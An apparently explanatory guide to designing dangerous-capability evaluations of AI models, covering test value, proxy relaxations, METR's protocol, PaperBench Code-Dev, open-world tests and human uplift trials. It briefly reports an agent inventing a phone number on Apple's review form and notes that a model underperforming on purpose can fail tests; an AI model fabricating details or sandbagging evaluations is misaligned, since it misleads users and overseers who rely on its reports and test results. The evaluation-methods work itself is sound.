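People may also disagree about what should happen without a test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers must show a model to be dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. If the default is to release the model, a test changes the decision only when it indicates danger. When the default is restriction, the test has to indicate safety convincingly, so evaluators should put more effort into not missing dangerous capabilities.

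### Whose losses count

The example assumes that the company bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that it would bear only 20 of the 100 units of damage but pay the full 8 for safeguards. Without a test, it would release, since its expected loss would be only 2. The 95% test would be worth 0.42 to the company, and a few days' delay would be enough to make it skip the test. For society, the same test would reduce the expected loss, including the cost of safeguards, from 10 to 1.98, a gain of 8.02.

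Gupta and colleagues also note that firms may test less than regulators would prefer. They point to American courts, which in the late 1960s began to hold carmakers liable when a car's design made injuries worse, even if human error caused the crash. Liability gave carmakers a reason to pay for crash tests, although a single dummy can cost $100,000 to $1 million.

A legal duty to test might not be enough to make the company use safeguards. If it would bear only 10 units of the damage, it would want safeguards only when the chance of danger was above 80%. An alarm raises the chance to 51%, so the company would still release without safeguards. The regulator would have to make it liable for more of the damage or require safeguards after an alarm.

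### Trust, science and results that nobody acts on

Evaluations can also build public trust and scientific knowledge. Bova and colleagues note that testers often want to learn why systems are becoming more dangerous, predict new risks or study ways to reduce them. The formula can include the value of this knowledge if someone names the later decision it would improve, such as which safeguards to develop for the next model. Trust is harder to quantify, so a team may do better to list it separately than to invent a number. Neither benefit is a strong reason to delay a release, because the company can usually run a test for scientific purposes afterwards.

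A more damaging possibility is that the company ignores an accurate result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that other priorities may override correct findings. Bova and colleagues name competition between developers as one cause. They observed in 2024 that companies faced no explicit consequences for breaking voluntary promises to act on dangerous results.

If the company always releases after a clear result but adds safeguards after only half of all alarms, the value of the 95% test falls from 6.02 to 2.01. If it acts on fewer than about a quarter of alarms, testing is worse than adding safeguards to every model. Information never has negative value for an ideal user, but it can for a real company that treats a test as permission to release.

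*What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of health economics, describes a method by Fenwick and colleagues that compares the value of better information with the value of putting existing knowledge into practice. For the company that acts on half of its alarms, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only 0.23, while acting on every alarm would add 4.01.

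The company can make action more likely by publishing its decision rule before the test, or by giving an outside body the power to enforce it. It will still face pressure to make exceptions, because 49% of alarms in this example are for safe models. Overriding an alarm always saves 8 units, but about half the time the model is unsafe and the override also loses 100.

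## How is an ideal evaluation turned into one a team can run?

A team can start by writing down the experiment that would answer its question if money, time and the law were no obstacle. In the insider case, the company would recruit several hundred developers who work at waterworks and have no security training. It would give half of them the model without its safeguards, then count how many in each half managed to wipe a server at their own plant.

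Nobody can run this experiment, because attacking real waterworks is illegal and could leave people without water. The team therefore identifies the infeasible parts and replaces them one at a time:

1. Copies of the plants' networks replace the real ones.
2. An agent working alone replaces a developer who uses the model. (Randomised trials with people are sometimes possible, but they are slow and expensive.)
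3. Twenty networks replace several hundred.
4. An automatic check for a wiped server replaces an expert's judgement of the damage.

For each replacement, the team records the assumption it adds, whether that assumption makes the model look more or less able, how large the error might be, and a check or safety margin. In step 2, the team assumes the agent alone does as well as a developer with its help. This probably makes the model look less able, because a developer knows the plant and can correct the model's mistakes. The error might be a factor of two. As a check, the team could give the agent a network map and an employee's login, or have a developer work with it on three of the networks.

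If the team changes one part of the evaluation at a time, each design differs from the previous one by a single assumption. If the team can run both designs on a few cases, it can directly measure the error that assumption introduces.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out a similar series of steps for cyber risks. It derives proxy tasks from models of the risk, defines the settings in which to run them, and connects the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable. Each step can introduce an unstated assumption.

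The direction of an error matters as much as its size. In the earlier example, releasing a dangerous model cost 100 and adding safeguards to a safe one cost 8, so the company should prefer relaxations that make the model look more capable than it is. It needs a safety margin for any relaxation that makes the model look less capable. Suppose the model fails all 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, its success rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. If a better scaffold could double that rate, and a developer's help could double it again, the upper limit rises to 12%, which is above the 10% threshold. Giving the agent everything an insider knows might remove the second doubling and bring the limit back to 6%. The doubling assumed for the scaffold also needs evidence, since a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success on buffer overflows 14-fold.

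### Common relaxations and their errors

| Relaxation | Assumption it adds | How able the model looks | Check or margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a task for the whole | The untested parts are no obstacle, or the success rates of the parts combine in a known way | Too able if the team tests one part; often not able enough if it multiplies the rates of several | Run the whole task a few times from start to finish |
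| Simulated surroundings for real ones | The simulation has the same obstacles and opportunities | Too able if alarms and defenders are missing; not able enough if useful tools are | Have a professional attempt the job in both, or try a harmless real version |
| Automatic grading for expert grading | The automatic check accepts what an expert would accept | Too able if the check is lax; not able enough if it is too strict | Have experts regrade a sample of passes and failures |
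| An older model's result for a new test | The new model has no dangerous ability that the comparison misses | Usually not able enough | Fix in advance the improvement that triggers a new test |
| Few cases for many | The chosen cases are typical | Either | Run the full set on one or two models and compare |

The error from testing a task in parts can be very large. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested whether two Gemini 1.0 models could do tasks that might help an AI system spread by itself. They divided one task, implementing a research paper, into four milestones and started the agent ten times at each one from a prepared state. Each model failed all 40 of its unguided runs. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Phuong and colleagues used these results to calculate an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task.

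Forty failures at the whole task would support a much weaker claim. The same kind of calculation, with a uniform prior, gives a 97.5% upper limit of 8.6% on the success rate, or about one in 12. The milestone method's limit is more than 200 times lower because it relies on the assumptions that the prepared states resemble those the agent would reach by itself and that success rates at different milestones are independent.

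Success at one step may not be independent of success at the others. Suppose a model succeeds at each of four steps on half of the company's simulated networks. If the successes are independent, it completes 6% of attacks, but if they always fall on the same networks, it completes 50%. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone estimates can understate success on the complete task, and this dependence between steps may be one reason.

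METR (2026) measured the error in automatic grading on SWE-bench Verified and found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, The Decoder reports. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on their ability. OpenAI points out that automatic grading can also reject valid solutions when the tests were written to check one particular fix.

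An expert review of a sample can correct for both errors. If *s* is the automatic score, *a* the share of passes that experts accept and *b* the share of failures that they would also accept, the corrected score is:

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

If the automatic score is 60% and experts would accept half of the passes and none of the failures, the corrected score is 30%. If they would also accept a tenth of the failures, it is 34%. In the insider test, the failures counted in *b* would include attacks that ruined a server's data without wiping it.

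Shortened tests often preserve the order of models better than their scores. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of algorithm design, has a lite version with fewer problems. Across 73 results, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.92. But the line relating them had a slope of only about 0.7, so *ALE-Bench* advises against comparing scores across versions. A company that set a threshold on the full test could not use the same threshold on the shortened test.

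The error from simulated surroundings is the hardest to measure, because the real version is usually the one that nobody may run.

### Tests that settle the question in one direction

As with HonestCyberEval, failure on an easier task is more informative than success. Let *p*(easy) be the model's success rate on the relaxed task and *p*(real) its rate on the real job. If the relaxed task is at least as easy for the model in every respect, then:

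*p*(real) ≤ *p*(easy)

An upper limit on the success rate in the easier test is then also an upper limit on the rate against a real waterworks. If the company gives the agent a network map, a working login and a network without alarms, and the agent still succeeds less than 3% of the time, its rate against a real waterworks should be below 3% too. If the agent succeeded 50% of the time, the company would know only that the real rate is no higher than 50%. It would need a harder test to tell whether the real rate is below a 10% threshold.

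Conversely, if the model succeeds under conditions harsher than an attacker would face, it can do the real job, so the company does not need to make the test more realistic.

This way of ruling out a capability works only if the real task requires the relaxed one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this condition proxy task validity, meaning that a system that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the dangerous task. The condition fails if there is an unexpected way to do the dangerous task without the skill the proxy tests. Suppose the company tests only lateral movement, and the model fails. A real insider might still reach the server without that skill by finding an administrator's password in a shared folder.

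The logic also fails if even one change makes the test harder. A network without alarms makes the attack easier, but a missing software tool makes it harder, and nobody can tell from the score which effect is larger. Bugs are a common cause of added difficulty. To catch them, METR recommends reading the transcript of every run that fell short of full marks and checking that success approaches 100% as the tasks get easier. Reading failed runs is a good use of limited staff time because the conclusion depends on them.

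An evaluation can also mislead if it treats the model as fixed and tests it alone. An attacker might use one model to plan and another to carry out the plan. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that testing each model separately would miss this. A model may also fail with today's tools and pass with next year's, so evaluators should set a date after which a failing result no longer counts. A model that underperforms on purpose can fail even the easiest version of a test.

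### METR's 2024 protocol

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether an AI system could cause catastrophic harm by acting on its own. The ideal experiment would be to release the system and see what happened. METR wanted a substitute that a small team could complete in about a month with a few million dollars. It gave $2 million as a reasonable limit, since a developer that ran ten such evaluations a year would then spend $20 million.

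The protocol replaces autonomous harm with a set of computer tasks, which METR divided into seven levels by the time they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each level covers tasks about four times as long as the level before. Level 6 tasks take 64 to 256 hours, such as finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm that exploits it. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the seven averages to get a total *L*, and converts it to a time horizon in hours:

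*H* = 4^*L* / 60

A model that scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero on the last two, has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. This calculation predates the 50% time horizon that METR now reports, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

METR added checks for several of the assumptions. The token budget had to be worth at least twice the cost of having a person do the same task. Evaluators had to improve the model on separate practice tasks until another team could not quickly and predictably do better. If the confidence interval included the threshold, the developer had to repeat the tests or treat the model as above the threshold.

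The final safety margin was the threshold itself. METR thought that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. METR called this bound very conservative, and later models soon made it impractical. By the formula, a horizon below one hour requires a total below 2.95. A model that completed every task up to about an hour and nothing longer would have a total of 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes, so it would not pass.

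The formula assumes that tasks are harder for models if they take people longer. METR invented a profile in which this fails. The model succeeds at only 70% of tasks that take several minutes but still succeeds at 20% of tasks that take a month. The formula gives it a horizon of 2.8 hours. METR told evaluators to treat such a profile as a warning that the score is misleading. A horizon below one hour can be reassuring only if success rates fall steadily with task length.

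METR acknowledged that little evidence supported the scale. It had not shown by experiment that the score rises smoothly as models improve, and each of the top two levels had only one or two tasks. It also thought a stricter confidence interval would add little, because most of the uncertainty was about whether the threshold was in the right place.

Averaging success rates suited this threat better than it would the insider case. METR reasoned that an autonomous system would have to complete dozens of routine tasks in a row, so it would not get far if it succeeded at only 10% of them. For the insider, one success in ten attempts could be enough.

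Because the margin was cautious, METR expected some false alarms. It suggested that a developer whose model crossed the threshold should often pause to build a better test before paying for expensive safeguards. But the developer would then be rewriting the test under pressure to get a particular answer, so METR wanted independent experts to examine the new version. It also asked for cheaper approximations whose relationship to the full evaluation was roughly known.

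### PaperBench Code-Dev

PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, has a cheaper version, and there is a published comparison of the two. In the full test, the agent submits code and a script that should run every experiment. The evaluator runs the script on a fresh machine. An automated judge then checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper.

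PaperBench Code-Dev omits the run on the fresh machine, and the judge marks only the code. This removes the need for graphics processors. Starace and colleagues expected attempts to take half as long, which would reduce the agent's fees for 20 papers from $8,000 to $4,000. Grading falls from $66 to $10 per paper. The total cost for 20 papers therefore falls from $9,320 to $4,200, or about 55%, but most of this saving is an estimate based on the expected shorter attempts.

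Code-Dev adds the assumption that code which looks correct will work. In theory, correct code must produce the right results, but Starace and colleagues say nobody can fully judge whether code is correct without running it. Code-Dev makes models look more capable. With the same scaffold, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test.

If this gap were constant, the team could simply correct for it. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results:

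full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

A Code-Dev score of 43.4% gives a predicted full score of 24.5%, almost exactly what o1 achieved. But a fitted line of this kind always passes through the average, so this match is not evidence that it predicts other scores well. With a correlation of only 0.48 between the two scores, Code-Dev accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. The comparison covers a single model, so it cannot show whether Code-Dev would rank several models correctly. Starace and colleagues call the correlation weak and recommend Code-Dev only as a preliminary, noisy indication.

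A very low Code-Dev score still helps rule out full replication, because an agent that cannot write the code cannot reproduce the results. This is not certain, because an agent without a graphics processor has fewer chances to find its mistakes by running experiments, so Code-Dev may be harder in one respect.

Later users have made further cuts. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a smaller set of Code-Dev papers and an automated judge, and stopped each agent after one hour because PaperBench's original agents had improved little after that point. Those agents ran on older models, and a newer model might make good use of the extra time. Each cut is reasonable by itself, but the correlation of 0.48 does not account for their combined effect.

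The full test has also become cheaper. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a complete evaluation with GPT-5.4 as the judge costs about $832 for 20 papers, and that this still limits repeated runs. If that figure includes the agent's fees, the full test now costs less than the shortcut was expected to cost in 2025. A team should therefore check current prices before it adopts a shortcut that someone else took to save money.

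### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues instead kept the real setting and gave up sample size when they asked an agent to publish an iPhone app. They call this kind of test an open-world evaluation, meaning a long, messy, real-world task that evaluators judge by studying a few runs closely.

The agent spent about 45 minutes and $25 building and submitting the app. It then spent about $975 checking for Apple's decision, which took ten days. At that price, repeating the run 100 times would cost about $100,000 and mean sending 100 trial apps to Apple's reviewers.

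The design includes human help. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. An automated benchmark would have had to avoid these obstacles or count them against the agent. Reading the logs also revealed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Even a real-world grade can be coarse, since Apple approved an app whose sound switch did nothing.

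Such a test also assumes that a handful of runs is informative. The agent may look more reliable than it is, because it can get help and needs to succeed only once. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and, where possible, reporting how often the agent succeeds for a given budget. They also warn that open-world evaluations cannot rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ. Repeating a test a year later may not help either, since the agent can find more information online by then.

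*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a question that benchmarks handle badly. In most tests of AI research, an agent has to improve a given metric, such as a model's training speed, so the tests don't measure how well it chooses what to investigate. Other evaluators have submitted AI-written papers for anonymous peer review, but peer review is unreliable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

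Kirgis and colleagues instead took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was how to control a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to cover the fees for running it, graphics processors for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

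The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but did not change direction. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for fees unspent.

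The result was informative partly because it differed from expectations. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix, but it did not. The median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The two failures came from something close to a one-sided test, because the conditions favored the agents. The agents did not have to find a research question, they got an extra day to improve drafts that their own reviews had rated as weak rejections, and a person fixed a bug in the scaffold. However, the count alone is weak evidence, since two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The clear rejections and the detailed logs are stronger evidence.

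Elicitation and grading also had weaknesses. Anthropic limits the research abilities of its stronger Fable 5 model, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it properly. The scaffold bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. To check the scaffold, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw many of the same failures. But this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

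Kirgis and colleagues tested two models on two questions, which is too few to support their broad conclusion that current frontier models cannot solve open-ended research questions that take weeks. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that these agents could do the engineering but showed poor judgement about what to investigate and when to start again. They acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released much of the underlying material so that others can check their interpretation.

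### Three types of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common types of assessment, which differ in how much of the real threat they keep. In the insider case, they might look like this:

| Type | Test in the insider case | Main assumption | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat simulation | Developers or agents attempt the whole attack on a copied network | The copy is close enough to a real plant | Very high; may not be feasible for every model |
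| Bottleneck | The model attempts lateral movement only | Insiders cannot succeed without this ability | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| Relative | The company compares the model's scores on cyber benchmarks with those of an earlier model | The benchmarks follow the dangerous ability, and the earlier model really was safe | Days |

A threat simulation stays closest to the ideal experiment. The company does not need to know which ability is holding attackers back. But the simulation uses substitutes for anything illegal or unsafe, and it can accidentally remove obstacles. In a biological study, for example, the organisers provide a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a negative result may reflect a small sample or an unlucky choice of scenario.

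A bottleneck assessment tests one ability that experts consider necessary for an attack, instead of testing the whole attack. In biology, a developer might compare a novice who uses the model with an expert. If the novice does much worse, the developer can argue that the bottleneck remains. This argument fails if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck. For example, a model that cannot invent a new biological threat might still help someone produce a known one.

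In a relative assessment, the company compares the new model with one already considered safe instead of measuring the threat itself. It can argue that the new model is weaker than one considered safe without safeguards, or that it is about as strong as one considered safe with safeguards and will get the same ones. This argument is reasonable when both models are far below the threshold, but close to the threshold, a small improvement on a benchmark could correspond to a serious increase in danger. It is also weak when the new model gains a new kind of ability, such as controlling a computer, that the old benchmarks do not cover.

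Some evaluations fall between these types. The company's 20 simulated networks go beyond a bottleneck assessment because the agent must reach and wipe a server, but they are not a full threat simulation because no human insider takes part. A more realistic assessment can also help calibrate a less realistic one. If the company runs a full simulation once, it can see what level of skill at lateral movement is associated with successful attacks, and use that level as the threshold in later bottleneck tests.

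### Can the assumptions be tested?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit them to outside experts. For an existing model, they list the assumptions that the developer has considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. They are again more hopeful about evaluations of human misuse than of systems that act on their own, which might find methods that no person would consider.

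Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers often look for an early-warning ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can currently show that the abilities must appear in this order, or that the gap between them will be long enough for a developer to stop.

Some assumptions are easy to test. Experts can regrade 50 attempts to measure the error of an automatic check, and a team can compare a short test with the full one on a few models. To test whether results on parts of a job predict results on the whole job, the team can compare the two on simpler jobs, where running both is feasible. It still has to assume that the relationship holds for harder jobs.

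Evidence can refute other assumptions but never fully confirm them. If even one professional breaks into a copied network without lateral movement, that ability is not necessary. If nobody does, the assumption that it is necessary becomes more credible, though a less obvious route may exist. Evidence about elicitation has the same limit. METR considers it moderately good evidence if a developer's team cannot greatly improve a model's performance in a month, but notes that the team may have missed a simple trick and that general progress may make improvement easier later.

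The hardest thing to test is whether a list of threats is complete. The company could ask two groups of experts to make separate lists. If one group names 20 threats, the other names 15, and 12 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together the groups have found 23 different threats, so about two are missing. The estimate is probably too low, because both groups will tend to think of the same obvious threats, and it does not cover threats that no human expert would think of.

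Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They say several assumptions cannot meet that standard today, so the rule would halt much of this work no matter how carefully developers tested. They accept this consequence but still want developers to run evaluations even when they cannot justify the assumptions, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

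A regulator that does not want to go that far could still require the list of assumptions. Outside experts could then see which ones the company had tested, covered with a safety margin, or simply accepted. If the company released the insider model because 100 attempts had failed, the experts could ask for its evidence that a better scaffold would at most double the success rate.

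## When is a study with human participants worth its cost?

An uplift study puts back the person whom the agent replaced in the insider case, and measures the causal effect of access to a model on what people achieve:

uplift = P(success with access) − P(success without access)

If 10% of developers with the model wipe the server and 5% of those without it do, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio of the two rates instead, which here is 2.

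A test of the model alone doesn't measure how often people succeed with the model, or how often they would succeed with a search engine instead. People using the model may do better than an agent working alone, but they may also do worse, because they ask the wrong questions or don't recognise a wrong answer.

### How a trial works

The evaluator recruits people who resemble the users of concern, decides at random who gets the model, gives everyone the same task and compares the two groups' results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation. If the gap in success is larger than chance would explain, access to the model probably caused it.

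Some parts of a study with human participants are harder with AI than in a drug trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so researchers use students or professionals, whose motives differ. Participants' skill with AI also affects the result, since a beginner may gain little from a model today but much more after six months of practice. The comparison group always has some technology, and the measured uplift depends on whether that is a search engine or last year's model. If attackers can already use last year's model, uplift over that model is more relevant to a release decision.

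Participants also know whether they have the model, so those who expect it to help may try harder. Evaluators can still hide who had the model from the people who score the results. Pay can also affect how hard participants try. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, but also less reason to persist than an attacker would have.

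Cheating is a serious problem because people in the comparison group can easily open a chatbot. Suppose a fifth of them secretly use the model and gain as much from it as the group that was given it. The comparison group's success rate rises from 5% to 6%, and the measured uplift shrinks from 5 points to 4. The evaluator then needs about two-thirds more participants to detect the uplift. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they lend participants restricted laptops, block websites, or let participants admit to cheating at the end without losing pay.

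### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest public trial of AI's effect on novices doing potentially dangerous biology in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, they randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

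The participants worked alone for eight weeks, from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model a workflow that could be misused. The team gave them equipment and materials but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before scoring them. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

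The primary outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was on a task that 68.8% completed with AI and 55.3% without it (*P* = 0.059).

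Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. The model gives a success ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

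*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a standard form for such claims, which includes the population, kind of access, effect and its interval, comparison, period and limits. For this trial, the claim would be roughly that access to mid-2025 models changed novices' success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) over eight weeks, compared with internet access alone. Claims about other models or people need more evidence.

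The result makes an average gain of more than about 2.6 times per task unlikely under those conditions. It does not rule out a doubling, which lies well inside the interval, so a policymaker would be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "no uplift". The result also does not cover people with more training. It does not cover a whole project either, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and set the steps as separate tasks. They warn against using their estimate for the worst case at the frontier.

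The results depended heavily on which outcome was measured. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with access to AI models from about the same period were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using AI. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand skills better than text does. A developer who looked only at the computer-based results might have overestimated how much these models would help a novice in the laboratory.

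### How many people does a trial need?

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which were also too high. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed the tasks. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

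A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. To distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one, the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

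| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 | 230 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 330 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 130 |

Most studies are much smaller. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a study with two groups of 55 would have an 80% chance of detecting the model's effect only if the model raised the success rate to about 23% or more.

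The last column shows the effect of the stricter significance level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The stricter level is reasonable for a scientific claim but a poor fit for a release decision when missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm. If a team kept 430 people per group and adopted the stricter level, its power to detect the doubling would fall from 80% to about 50%. The paper's 33 guidelines also include registering plans in advance and, where possible, having the data independently checked. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

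For the insider case, suppose 860 developers each spend two working days on a copied network at $100 an hour. Their wages total about $1.4 million, compared with $110,000 for the whole agent test. The company counts a model as dangerous if it at least doubles a 5% success rate. The trial catches at least 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2.5% of models with no effect. With the earlier prior of 10% and a unit of loss worth $1 million, the trial is worth about $5.2 million, or $3.8 million after wages.

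The agent test that caught 70% of dangerous models had a net value of $3.6 million. If each week of delay costs $1 million, the trial with human participants loses its advantage over that test when it delays the release by more than about a day. A trial this large is therefore rarely the best choice for a single release. It makes more sense if it can run without delaying the release, or if the company can use the result for several models.

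### What do cheaper designs give up?

A trial can use fewer participants if it measures progress towards the goal, not just final success. Suppose 35% of developers without the model and 50% of those with it reach the right part of the network, and in each group a fifth of those who get that far then wipe the server. The evaluator needs about 170 people per group to detect the difference at the first stage, but about 1,350 per group to detect the difference between 7% and 10% at the end.

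The saving depends on people who reach the first stage being equally likely to finish in both groups. If the model helps weaker developers reach that stage but not get past it, only 14% of its users who get there might finish, and both groups would have a final completion rate of 7%. In a similar result from Hong and colleagues, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps, yet slightly fewer finished the core tasks. The trial lasted eight weeks, and a longer one might have turned the early lead into completions.

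A shorter or easier task raises the success rate in both groups, so the study needs fewer participants. To detect a doubling of the success rate from 20% to 40%, an evaluator needs only 80 people per group. But a model may help people with a two-hour task and not with an eight-week one, where they have to notice and repair their own mistakes. And if the task is too easy, everyone succeeds without help and the trial cannot detect uplift.

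A small observational study can barely estimate the size of AI's effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reported on ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three people with AI and one without it completed the three-day procedure on the first attempt. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the completion rates harder to interpret.

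The study shows in detail how people use a model. During preparation, for example, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should aim for such descriptions and give up on formal significance tests, because people and settings vary too much. This seems right for finding out where safeguards might work, but it is less convincing for a company with a fixed threshold, which still needs to know roughly how large the uplift is.

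One suggestion is that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI access should have at least 100 people, so that the study can catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. But at that rate, a group of 100 still has a 37% chance of having no successes. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 300 people.

Other substitutes remove the physical task. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some participants used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and then revised that plan with its help, which let the team distinguish help with starting a plan from help with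 improving one. The model sometimes gave expert-level instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains. A written plan shows what someone intends to do, but many novices could not carry out a good plan.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, is even quicker. It can prove that the model is able to give such help, but without a comparison group it can't show how much the help changes what non-experts achieve. A question benchmark needs no participants and costs little to repeat, but it relies on the assumption that the model's knowledge reaches the user.

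Evaluators can also have a language model play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real people on customer-service tasks, using only one benchmark and one agent, built on GPT-4o. According to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

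A simulation might still help a team choose what to test with people. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tested simulated respondents in experiments on when people rely on an AI's answer. The best one's estimate of how reliance changed between subjects was off by 8.3 percentage points, compared with an expected error of about 3.5 points for a second human study. A team could use such a simulation to look for large effects but would miss or misjudge small ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) recommends checking each kind of simulation against real people, though not repeating every task with them.

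### When people refuse to work without AI

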